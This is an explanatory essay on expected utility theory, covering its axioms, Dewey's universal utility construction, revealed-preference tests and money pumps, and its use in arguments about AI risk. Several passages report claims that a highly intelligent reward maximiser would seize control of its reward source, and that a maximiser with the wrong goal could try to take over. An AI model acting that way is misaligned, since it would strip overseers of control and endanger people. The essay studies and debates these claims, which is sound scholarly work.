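# Utility maximisation as a model of agents: where it fits, where it misleads, and whether maximisers are dangerous

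## What it means to say that an agent maximises utility

Expected utility theory is a model of choice under uncertainty. An agent fits the model if it behaves as though it scored every possible result of its actions, averaged the scores for each option, weighted by probability, and chose the option with the highest average. Economists apply the model to shoppers, investors and bidders, biologists apply it to foraging animals, and AI researchers apply it to the machines they build. Some researchers use it to describe what agents do, and others use it to work out what agents should do.

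An agent is anything that chooses between options. It is usually a person, but a firm, a crow or a chess program may also qualify. An outcome is one way things could end up, described in enough detail to cover whatever the agent cares about. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability, so a certain outcome is a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. A preference is a comparison between two options. Many economists define preferences by behaviour, so that preferring tea to coffee means choosing tea when both are on offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers think a preference is a judgement that one option is better, and use that judgement to explain the choice.

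### The formula

A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If a lottery L yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose she gives 10 to staying dry without an umbrella to carry, 5 to staying dry with one, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the scores were 8, 4 and 2 instead, she would rank the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she would leave it at home. Her choice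 therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the scores as well as their order, and anyone using the model has to explain where those sizes come from.

Money was the first candidate for what an agent maximises. The seventeenth-century founders of probability theory took the fair price of a gamble to be its average payoff. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli thought of a game that broke this rule, and in 1728 Gabriel Cramer simplified it. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and collects one écu if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, doubling each time. Each possible stopping point adds half an écu to the average payoff (1 × ½, 2 × ¼, 4 × ⅛), and there are infinitely many of them, so the average is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay more than a small sum to play.

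According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, Cramer's explanation was that people value money by the use they can make of it, and that a hundred million gives more satisfaction than ten million but less than ten times as much. If a sum is worth its square root, the game has an expected worth of about 1.71, the same as just under three écus for certain. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published a similar solution in 1738, using a logarithm instead of the square root. Either curve also explains ordinary caution. With square roots, $100 for sure scores 10 and a coin flip between $50 and $150 scores about 9.66, so the agent takes the sure $100 even though the coin flip pays the same on average.

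### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Cramer and Bernoulli proposed a curve and hoped readers would find it plausible. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern instead started with an agent's preferences between lotteries and worked out which patterns of preference the expected utility formula can reproduce.

Write L ≽ M if the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M if it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M if it is indifferent. Write pL + (1−p)N for the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. The four axioms, for any lotteries L, M and N, are these:

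- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. Of any two options the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1−p)N ~ M for some probability p. Some mixture of the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for any p above zero. Blend an equal share of some third lottery into each of two others, and the agent's preference between them stays as it was.

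By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Each axiom has been questioned. Completeness requires a rational agent to be able to compare any two options, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Economists who equate preference with choice see little difficulty in this, since the agent must end up choosing something, but it is a substantial demand if preferences are judgements. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start, which is known as a money pump. Continuity seems wrong for catastrophes, because many people insist that they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out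 that the same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 note.

The independence axiom allows the formula to be a plain weighted average, with no extra terms for interactions between the prizes in a lottery. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) omits this axiom from its list, but the theorem is false without it.

Here is the theorem at work. A student ranks three summer jobs: A in a laboratory, B in a library, C at a car wash, with A ≻ B ≻ C. She is indifferent between B for sure and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Two of the numbers are ours to pick, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Indifference means equal expected utility, hence

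u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Suppose she now faces a new choice between two lotteries. Lottery L gives an even chance of A or B, and lottery M gives a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. Their expected utilities are EU(L) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and EU(M) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If she maximises expected utility, she will choose M, even though only M carries any risk of the car wash.

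The axioms give the same answer without the formula. Since B is exactly as good to her as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, independence lets us replace B with that gamble inside L. L then becomes an 85% chance of A and a 15% chance of C, while M is a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. She prefers A to C, so she prefers M, which gives her the better chance of A.

The general proof runs along the same lines. Give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0, use continuity to find the mixture of the two that matches each outcome in between, and use independence to boil every lottery down to a single chance of the best outcome against the worst. On this scale that chance is the lottery's expected utility. If the student takes L after all, she has broken an axiom, and no utility function over these three outcomes fits her choices. (Her defender might redescribe the outcomes until one does fit,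 which raises the suspicion that some utility function fits any behaviour whatever.)

The student's lotteries came with stated probabilities, but real choices rarely do. Buchak's *Decision Theory* uses the example of a cook who has five eggs in a bowl and does not know whether the sixth is rotten to explain how the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory in 1954. Savage described an act as a list of what would happen in each possible state of the world. Adding the sixth egg to the bowl, for example, gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. He showed that an agent whose preferences over such acts obey his longer set of axioms has both a utility function and a set of probabilities that together reproduce those preferences. In principle, an observer could infer the agent's beliefs as well as her values from her choices.

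### What the numbers mean

The choice of 1 and 0 for the student's best and worst jobs was arbitrary. Multiply all her utilities by 10 and add 20, and A, B and C get 30, 27 and 20. L now scores 28.5 and M scores 29, so M still wins. Replacing a utility function u with au + b, where a is positive, doesn't change any prediction, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities also stay the same. On either scale, the step up from the library to the laboratory is three-sevenths of the step up from the car wash to the library. But it is meaningless to call one job "twice as good" as another. We also can't use the numbers to compare how good the jobs are for different people. A second student could have the same preferences, and so an identical utility function, but find all three jobs delightful while the first finds them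 all dreary.

In modern decision theory, utility measures an agent's preferences, whatever they are for. The word is misleading because Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians used it to mean pleasure or happiness. A parent who would die to save her child assigns a higher utility to the child's survival than to her own, and a donor who would rather give to charity than dine out can maximise expected utility as strictly as a selfish person can.

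An expected utility maximiser may be very cautious with money, as the square-root example showed, but its caution comes entirely from the curve of u. It is indifferent between two lotteries with equal expected utility, however widely the utilities in one of them are spread. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes this point about perfectly rational agents in general.

### Three claims in one word

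To call an agent a maximiser may be a claim about its choices, about its insides, or about where it ought to end up.

The weakest claim is that the agent's choices match those of some expected utility maximiser, whatever goes on inside it. Such an agent is called an as-if maximiser, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes nothing stronger. An explicit maximiser internally scores its options with a utility function and chooses the one with the highest score.

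*Rational Decisions*, Russell and Song's lecture slides for an AI course at Berkeley, uses a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses from a lookup table to distinguish as-if maximisers from explicit ones. Suppose a programmer works out the best move in every position, writes the moves into a table and throws the working away. The finished program finds the current position in the table and plays the move beside it. It plays exactly like an agent that values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −1 and expects its opponent to make no mistakes. But it is only an as-if maximiser, because it contains no values, probabilities or calculation.

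The difference shows when the situation changes. If three in a row were announced to be a loss, an explicit maximiser that understood the announcement could work out new moves, while the table would keep producing the old ones. The mathematician Levine (2026) gives a similar example in *Math for AI Safety*. If a thermostat is connected to a cooling unit instead of a heater, every fall in temperature makes it call for more cold air. Conversely, a program may consult a utility function at every step and still handle its probabilities so badly that its choices break the axioms.

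Some theorists resist the distinction between being a utility maximiser and being describable as one. If having a utility function just means having preferences with the right structure, then anyone who can be described as a maximiser is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that whenever the expected utility description fits an agent, so does another, on which the agent has beliefs that violate the laws of probability and fails to maximise expected utility. The agent's choices alone cannot show which description is true. Moscati holds that expected utility theory is only an as-if model of human beings, and that the same is true even of prospect theory, its best-known psychological rival.

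The last use of "maximiser" is to describe an ideal or a limit. The ideal is that agents ought to maximise expected utility. People who fail to do so are not evidence against it, just as mistakes in addition are not evidence against arithmetic. The limit is what agents are expected to approach as they improve, whether through learning, competition or deliberate self-correction. The claim that agents ought to maximise gives no support to this prediction that they will come closer to doing so.

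Both versions can require too much computation. In the classical picture, the agent must update its beliefs exactly and search a space of futures that grows exponentially, which Levine considers a serious drawback. In *Defining Intelligence*, the computer scientist Russell (2017) proposes a different ideal, which he calls bounded optimality. A finite machine can run only a finite set of programs, and the ideal is the one, or one of the few tied for best, that performs best in the environments the machine will face. That program may not calculate expected utilities, since taking the time to do so might make it act too late.

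### From economics into AI

According to Moscati's *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016), most economists accepted Bernoulli's version of the theory, with reservations, between the 1870s and the 1910s. They turned against it in the 1920s and 1930s, when the profession came to think that only the ranking of options had meaning, not the size of the gaps between their utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem reopened the question because it derived those gaps from preferences between lotteries alone. Paul Samuelson of MIT, at first a severe critic, changed his mind, and the theory dominated the economics of risk from the early 1950s to the 1990s. Experimental evidence against it as a description of people has accumulated since the 1970s, but it remains the standard tool in finance and game theory, partly because no rival has won comparable agreement.

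AI researchers were late to adopt decision theory. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, seldom used it. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) made the case for it, and *Introduction to This Special Issue* (Haddawy, 1999) reported a surge of interest over the previous five years. Part of the appeal was that the theory's failures as psychology did not matter to engineers, who were free to build the agent that economists had only imagined. Naudé quotes two computer scientists who describe their field's aim as "a synthetic homo economicus".

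Reinforcement learning, now the dominant way of training AI agents, fits the theory closely. The designer writes a reward function that scores the agent's behaviour, and training adjusts the agent towards higher scores. In Levine's notation, the goal is to find a policy π that maximises the expected value of u(τ). The policy is a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far, and τ is the whole course of events.

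The assumption became controversial when people used it to predict the behaviour of future machines. Writers on AI risk argued that training, competition or self-correction would remove a capable system's inconsistencies until it was in effect a maximiser, and that a maximiser with the wrong utility function, such as a count of paperclips, would endanger everyone. Critics have disputed both claims. Levine finds it plausible that competition favours agents that look like maximisers, but warns that a system trained on a reward function often does not adopt that function as its own goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites both an essay titled "Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent" and one titled "There are no coherence theorems".

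*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an AI with a strict utility function would have too many possible plans to evaluate, and that it is therefore "astronomically unlikely" to become able to exterminate humanity. That objection applies to an explicit maximiser that tries to check every plan, but not to a system that merely chooses as if it had, like the noughts-and-crosses table. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the axioms as a design choice, and its title amounts to a proposal to build machines that deliberately violate completeness and continuity.

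## Whether every agent counts as a utility maximiser

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. The AI researcher Daniel Dewey showed how to construct such a function for any agent, which raises the worry that we learn nothing about an agent by calling it a utility maximiser.

### Dewey's construction

*Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) compared designs for machines far more intelligent than people. A reward maximiser acts to collect as much reward as it can from an outside source, and Dewey argued that a very intelligent one would behave badly, for instance by seizing control of the source. An observation-utility maximiser applies its own utility function to its whole history of observations and actions. In a draft of the paper, Dewey proved that every agent is an observation-utility maximiser, so there is no behaviour typical of these machines as there is of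 reward maximisers.

The proof treats an agent A as a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns its next action. It defines a utility function U over complete histories: U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one A would have taken at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise. A single departure from A's rule makes the score 0, whatever happens afterwards, so an agent that maximises U must do what A does at every step. A always scores 1, the highest possible score, so A maximises U.

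A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above is a perfect maximiser of a utility function that rewards following that rule. A history in which the reading is 18 and the heating comes on scores 1, and one in which the heating stays off scores 0. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns right whenever it bumps into something is a perfect maximiser in the same way, and its score doesn't depend on whether the carpet ends up clean. Even if a fault leaves it spinning under the sofa all afternoon, it still maximises a function that gives that behaviour a 1.

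The all-or-nothing scoring matters because, if U instead gave one point for every step that matched the rule, an agent could sometimes score more by breaking the rule. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's rule sent it over the top of the stairs on its tenth step. A maximiser of total points would swerve, lose one point and go on collecting points on the landing, so it would no longer behave like the vacuum cleaner. Agents that act at random need different treatment because expected utility is an average. Tossing a coin between left and right can never score higher than the better of the two, so a machine that really tosses a coin can only be maximising a function that rates them equally. A function that gives every history 0 always meets this condition, and every agent maximises it, whatever the agent does.

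### The argument over generality

Tyler (2011) recommended Dewey's paper as one of the most important he had come across lately, in a newsgroup post also titled *Learning What to Value*. Tim Tyler had already been defending much the same idea on the web forum LessWrong, where people argued about it in several discussions in about 2010 and 2011. He held that an agent has a utility function if it is computable, meaning that a program could work out its next action from its inputs and internal state, which covers people as well as vacuum cleaners.

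Tyler considered this generality a merit. He argued that nobody faults the Turing machine for being an abstraction that covers every serial computer, and that Pythagoras's theorem is useful even though it is a tautology. He also thought it informative to split an agent into a utility function and a set of beliefs, because the split separates what stays fixed from what experience changes and shows where the agent is trying to steer the world.

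Tyler's opponents called Dewey's U the "Texas Sharpshooter" utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Finding out which action scores 1 requires running the agent, so the maximiser built from U contains a complete copy of the original agent. The copy picks an action, and the maximiser labels it 1 and performs it. Removing the labelling would not change the behaviour. When one opponent asked to see a thermostat's utility function, Tyler replied that for a bimetallic strip it would be fairly simple, since the strip bends in proportion to the temperature, but this only describes the thermostat.

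The opponents also rejected the comparison with human motives. They argued that knowing what a person wants is useful because it rules out most of the many things the person could do. A thermostat can do only two things, and knowing its switching temperature is enough to predict when it will do each.

They also argued that a utility function takes more bits than a direct description. Tyler answered that it need never take many more, because you can always wrap the labelling step around the shortest description of the agent. If the shortest program that reproduces the vacuum cleaner's behaviour is 8,000 bits long and the wrapper is 200, the utility version is 8,200 bits long. This is correct, but it supports their argument, because the extra 200 bits add no predictions.

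The opponents were right about Dewey's function, but this doesn't count against utility functions in general. The rules of chess, the aim of checkmate and a search procedure may together describe a strong chess program far more briefly than any list of the moves it would make. A proof that covers every agent can't establish whether a particular agent has such a short description, because that depends on the agent.

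### What the utility function scores

A machine that is offered two pieces of fruit at a time might take an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No utility function that scores only the fruit can fit these choices, because it would need u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherry) > u(apple). But a utility function can fit them if it scores outcomes such as "took the apple when the other fruit was a banana". There are six such outcomes, and the machine maximises a function that assigns 1 to the three it chooses and 0 to the other three.

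A utility function's domain is the set of things it assigns numbers to. If the domain is end states, the function scores only the state of the world after the agent has acted. That is a demanding standard, and it leaves out much of what people care about. A hiker who walks a loop finishes where she began, so her walk is wasted effort under a function that scores only where she ends up.

With whole histories as the domain, the hiker makes sense, but so does everyone else. A complete history happens at most once, and so no two choices ever involve exactly the same options. Someone who picks an apple over a banana on Monday and a banana over an apple on Tuesday has chosen between different pairs of histories, and no observer can convict her of inconsistency by watching her. (An observer could ask whether the day made any difference to her.)

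A utility function may also score an act together with the setting in which the agent performs it. The economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest shows why one might want this. The guest likes cake but never takes the largest slice, because she doesn't want to seem greedy. She takes the 100-gram slice when the only other slice is 120 grams. If the host adds a 140-gram slice, she takes the 120-gram one. No function of the slice alone can reproduce this, because the first choice requires u(100) > u(120) and the second requires u(120) > u(100).

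A utility function can score each slice by its weight, minus 1,000 if it is the largest on the plate. The slices then score 100 and −880 on the first plate, and 100, 120 and −860 on the second, so she takes the 100 and then the 120, as observed. Like the fruit machine's function, this one depends on the menu as well as the slice, but it is not a relabelling, because it was complete before the next plate arrived. It predicts that from slices of 90, 150 and 200 grams she will take the 150. If she takes the 200, the function is wrong. A richer domain is harmless as long as the function over it still rules out some choices.

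### Shah's argument about goals

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to how writers on AI risk had inferred that a system is dangerous from the fact that it maximises utility. Ronny Fernandez sets out the objection in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*. Its premises are that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It concludes that behaviour that maximises some utility function is not necessarily goal-directed.

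Shah supports the first premise with a version of Dewey's construction and the second with examples, including a robot that only twitches. The robot maximises a function that gives 1 to histories full of the right twitches. Nobody can exploit it with a bad series of trades, because it doesn't trade. It also doesn't try to protect its power supply so that it can keep twitching. If it breaks down, the history that scores 1 is the one in which it broke down at that moment.

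Shah also considers the objection that no intelligent machine would behave like this. He answers that, in principle, the robot could have an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about all sorts of results without any of that knowledge affecting its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and does not follow from the theorem.

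He asks readers to imagine a world without chance, which an AI can predict perfectly. Such a world has no real lotteries, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than that the AI's ranking of outcomes be transitive. It would be very surprising if transitivity alone implied that the AI would try to take over. Not every error in a utility function is alarming, either. If a function that scores histories 1 or 0 mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the resulting harm is a stubbed toe. Arguments that a small error would be disastrous depend on a particular sort of utility function, one that scores broad features of the world and can be pushed to extremes.

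The argument is valid, and most of the replies to it add a premise. One is that developers train AI systems by grading results. Such training would penalise a system that went round in circles, so it would be unlikely to produce a preference for histories that contain circles. This seems right, but it is a claim about training, and Shah had said that some such claim was needed. Other critics take the theorems to mean that if an agent cares about outcomes, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah accepts that too. He also expects an explicit maximiser to be goal-directed most of the time, because a utility function that someone can write down is probably simple.

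Fernandez calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah that coherence pushes agents towards having goals. This is a weaker claim than saying that coherence guarantees goals. Whether the push exists depends on whether agents with inconsistent or incomplete preferences actually lose out.

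One reply to Shah is to allow finer-grained outcomes. Keith Wynroe points out that a sufficiently fine-grained set of outcomes makes any behaviour coherent, but removes nearly all the predictive content that the warnings about AI rely on. Those warnings predict that a machine will remove inconsistencies from its preferences, but on Dewey's function it has none to remove.

### Testing purchases against budgets

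Economists give the claim content by fixing in advance what counts as the same option, then looking for choices that no utility function over those options could produce. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) sets out the standard test as applied to a shopper and proposes using it on language models. There, a researcher can generate as many choice problems as she likes and needs no answer key.

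The data are a list of shopping trips, with the prices and the basket the shopper bought on each. If she bought basket x when she could have afforded basket y, then x is directly revealed preferred to y. If x is directly revealed preferred to y and y to z, then x is revealed preferred to z, and the same holds for longer chains. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that, if x is revealed preferred to y, then on the trip when she bought y, x would have cost at least as much as she spent. Otherwise she could have bought a basket she likes at least as much as y and had money left over.

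Two trips are enough to break the axiom:

| Trip | Price of an apple | Price of a bun | Basket bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other trip's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 buns | £10 | £8 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 buns | £10 | £8 |

On the first trip she could have bought the second basket and had £2 left over, so the first basket is revealed preferred to the second. On the second trip she could have bought the first basket and had £2 left over, so the second basket is also revealed preferred to the first.

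The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains them all. "Well-behaved" means that the function is continuous, that it rises as the shopper gets more, and that it is concave, which rules out increasing returns. The theorem also turns the search for such a function into arithmetic. Each trip t needs a utility uₜ for the basket bought and a positive number λₜ for the worth of an extra pound, such that for every other trip s

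uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at trip t's prices − amount spent on trip t).

For the trips in the table, this gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because the right side is negative. No such numbers exist, so no utility function of this kind fits.

A shopper violates the axiom whether she slips once in a hundred trips or chooses chaotically throughout, so Afriat later introduced the critical cost efficiency index to measure how severe the violations are. Basket x counts as revealed preferred to y only if y cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent on x. The index is the largest e at which the clashes disappear, so a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. In the table, each rejected basket cost 80% of the amount spent, so the index is 0.8. She shops roughly like a maximiser who wastes up to a fifth of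 her money.

As Andrews notes, the index can also be 1 when the axiom fails. If the second basket were 6 apples and 2 buns, it would cost exactly £10 at the first trip's prices, so the first basket would still be revealed preferred to it, but only just. At the second trip's prices it would cost £14 and the first basket £8, so the axiom would fail. Yet any e below 1, however close, would remove the first comparison and therefore the contradiction, so the index would be 1. Andrews proves that such cases have probability zero if the experimenter draws the prices at random from a continuous range and the shopper always spends her whole budget. Other economists measure how much money an adversary could extract from the shopper's inconsistencies. Their indices are positive exactly when the axiom fails, but a tiny change in a basket can make them jump.

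The test can rule out utility maximisation only if the tester makes certain assumptions. One is that the shopper always prefers some nearby basket to the one she has, which is true if more is better. Without it, a function that rates all baskets equally explains every purchase. Another is that an apple on the first trip is the same good as an apple on the second. Without that, the clash in the table disappears, just as it did for the fruit on Monday and Tuesday. The budgets matter too. If only income changes and prices stay the same, a shopper who spends everything she has cannot break the axiom, even if she fills her basket by rolling dice. A high score means little unless the budgets cross often enough for careless choices to break the axiom.

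Passing the test also doesn't show that a buyer maximises expected utility, since Afriat's theorem is about baskets and not lotteries. Suppose a rain ticket pays £5 if it rains tomorrow and a dry ticket pays £5 if it doesn't. On one occasion rain tickets cost £2 and dry tickets £1, and a buyer spends £13 on six rain tickets and one dry. On another occasion both cost £1, and she spends £5 on two rain tickets and three dry. She could have afforded the second basket on the first occasion, when it would have cost £7. The first basket would have cost £7 on the second occasion, which was more than her £5 budget. Her choices therefore don't conflict, and some utility function over baskets explains both.

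But if her beliefs about the weather stayed the same, no expected utility function with diminishing returns explains her choices. On the second occasion she chose two rain tickets and three dry at equal prices, so a little more of either must have been worth the same to her. With six rain tickets and one dry, a little more rain cover should be worth less than that and a little more dry cover should be worth more, yet she paid twice as much for each rain ticket as for each dry one. Andrews describes a condition, published by Echenique and Saito in 2015, that generalises this comparison to any number of purchases. Buyers satisfy it if and only if some fixed set of probabilities and some concave utility function explain all their choices. A buyer who enjoys risk may therefore fail the condition and still be an expected utility maximiser.

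None of these tests assesses the agent's aims. Andrews stresses that a language model could pass them all and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

### Whether a goal predicts better than a mechanism

Most agents don't buy things, so we can't study how a crow or a vacuum cleaner chooses at different prices. Another approach is to return to the argument about bits and test whether a goal describes the behaviour better than the alternatives. *Taxonomy of agents* treats the ways that different disciplines describe a system as compression strategies, each of which makes different predictions and interventions possible.

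*Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) gives a way to calculate how likely a system is to be an agent. It describes a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. An observer starts with a prior probability for each kind of description, watches how the system moves, and updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. The paper tests the method on objects moving around a small grid.

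In a simplified case, a vacuum cleaner turns left or right at each of ten junctions, so it has 1,024 possible routes. An observer considers 16 equally likely destinations and finds that the route it took is the shortest way to only one of them, the charging dock. If agents always take the shortest way, this route had a probability of 1/16 under the agent description. If all routes are equally likely under the device description, its probability there was 1/1,024. An observer who started with even odds should now favour the agent description by 64 to 1.

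An observer who knows more about vacuum cleaners might instead use a device description made up of eight simple rules, all equally likely. One of them is "turn towards the stronger infrared signal", and the dock gives off infrared. That rule produces the observed route with certainty, so the device description gives the route a probability of at least 1/8, and the odds become at least 2 to 1 in favour of a device. The vacuum cleaner's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the answer depends on the observer's list of mechanisms and goals. Someone who cannot think of the right mechanism will tend to see many systems as agents.

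Matt MacDermott and his co-authors proposed a different measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing, rather than with predictions based on a mechanism. Given a utility function, their method considers noisy maximisers, which favour actions that lead to higher utility but are otherwise as random as possible. It picks the amount of noise that gives the best predictions of the system's actions, and the score is how much better those predictions are than treating every available action as equally likely.

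Suppose the vacuum cleaner turns towards the dock at nine of the ten junctions. The best-fitting noisy maximiser gives that turn a 90% chance at each junction, while a random guess gives it 50%. The maximiser's advantage over the random guess is 9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 5.3 bits. A vacuum cleaner that always turned towards the dock would score 10, and one that did so half the time would score 0.

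The infrared follower gets the maximum score on this measure because the comparison includes no rival mechanism. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. If almost any route leads to the dock, a system with that goal behaves much like one that is wandering, so knowing the goal does little to predict its behaviour. When researchers don't know the goal, they can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest score, but they must restrict the set. If it includes Dewey's function, every agent that follows a fixed rule, including a twitching robot, gets the maximum score.

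Both methods judge a system by its behaviour in observed situations. A vacuum cleaner that plans a route to a stored dock location and one that follows the dock's infrared signal may take identical routes for months. If the owner puts a mirror in the hall that misdirects the signal, the planner still reaches the dock, but the signal follower drives into the mirror. Until the two behave differently, a high score shows at most that the vacuum cleaner is an as-if maximiser.

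## Whether an agent that does not maximise can be exploited

The usual reason for expecting capable machines to become utility maximisers is that agents of any other kind sometimes throw things away. This is the coherence argument, and it has two premises:

- Exploitability: an agent that is not at least an as-if maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies, which are courses of action worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
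- Avoidance: sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.

If both are true, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be at least as-if maximisers of expected utility.

The argument seems to originate in the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), which holds that self-improvement leads every system towards the same design, the rational agent of economics. In a talk that year, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he explained that he had replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from its own point of view. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and petrol driving in circles. Omohundro presented it as a theorem that an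 agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

Omohundro supported the avoidance premise with a story about a bird that attacked its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for hours every day for a month. Natural selection had equipped the bird to behave sensibly in the situations its ancestors met, which did not include shiny bumpers. He thought a self-improving machine would look for such weaknesses in advance and remove them.

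The best-known later version is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He described a large family of "coherence theorems" by which any agent that doesn't defeat its own aims must look like an expected utility maximiser. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, the online encyclopedia for which he wrote the essay, gives much the same account. Yudkowsky admitted that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but he predicted that a machine much cleverer than us would look consistent to us because we couldn't spot its remaining mistakes.

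### Circular preferences

A money pump makes an agent pay for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with an example set in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it offers more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason.

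She pays the dean $20 to exchange her full professorship contract for the assistant professorship, another $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. She has lost $60 and holds the contract she started with, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

She can avoid being exploited by thinking ahead. If she knows that the dean will make only these three offers, she can see that she would accept the last one. Accepting the associate professorship would then leave her a full professor who had paid and gained nothing. She prefers the assistant professorship to that, so she turns down the associate professorship.

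Gustafsson also gives a version that works on someone who knows the whole scheme. The dean now makes the professor up to three offers and ends the meeting as soon as she accepts one. He first offers to let her keep the full professorship for $20, then to let her exchange it for the associate professorship, and then to let her exchange it for the assistant professorship. If she refuses all three, she keeps the full professorship and pays nothing.

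She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant professorship over the full one. At the offer before that, she would in effect be choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. Refusing the first offer therefore means becoming an associate professor. She would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so she accepts the first offer and pays $20 for a contract she already held.

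It might seem that she has no complaint, since she got something she preferred at every step. But she also prefers a full professorship to the same professorship with $20 missing, and by her own standards she has ended up with the worse of those two. (If she didn't care about money, the dean would have to charge her in something she did care about.)

### Preferences with gaps

An agent can also fail to maximise because it has no preference between some of its options. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. If you have no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to either pot would make you prefer it, so you are indifferent. You might also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg probably wouldn't make you prefer it, in which case you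 have a preferential gap. The completeness axiom allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps.

The egg is A, the egg minus a dollar is A−, and the album is B. You prefer A to A−, and neither is comparable with B. A dealer who knows this offers you the album for the egg. You have no preference between them, so you might accept. He then offers you the egg back for the album and a dollar. You have no preference between B and A− either, so you might accept again. If you do, you end up with A− when you could have kept A.

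This pump is weaker than the dean's because you could turn down either of the dealer's offers without going against your preferences, whereas the candidate would have gone against hers by refusing to pay. Gustafsson calls such pumps "non-forcing" and agrees that they are poor ways to swindle someone, since the dealer may end up only swapping an album for an egg.

Thornley suggests a policy that removes even the risk, which is never to choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. You turned down the egg when you took the album, so you won't take the egg minus a dollar. Keeping the album is no sacrifice, because you didn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to it.

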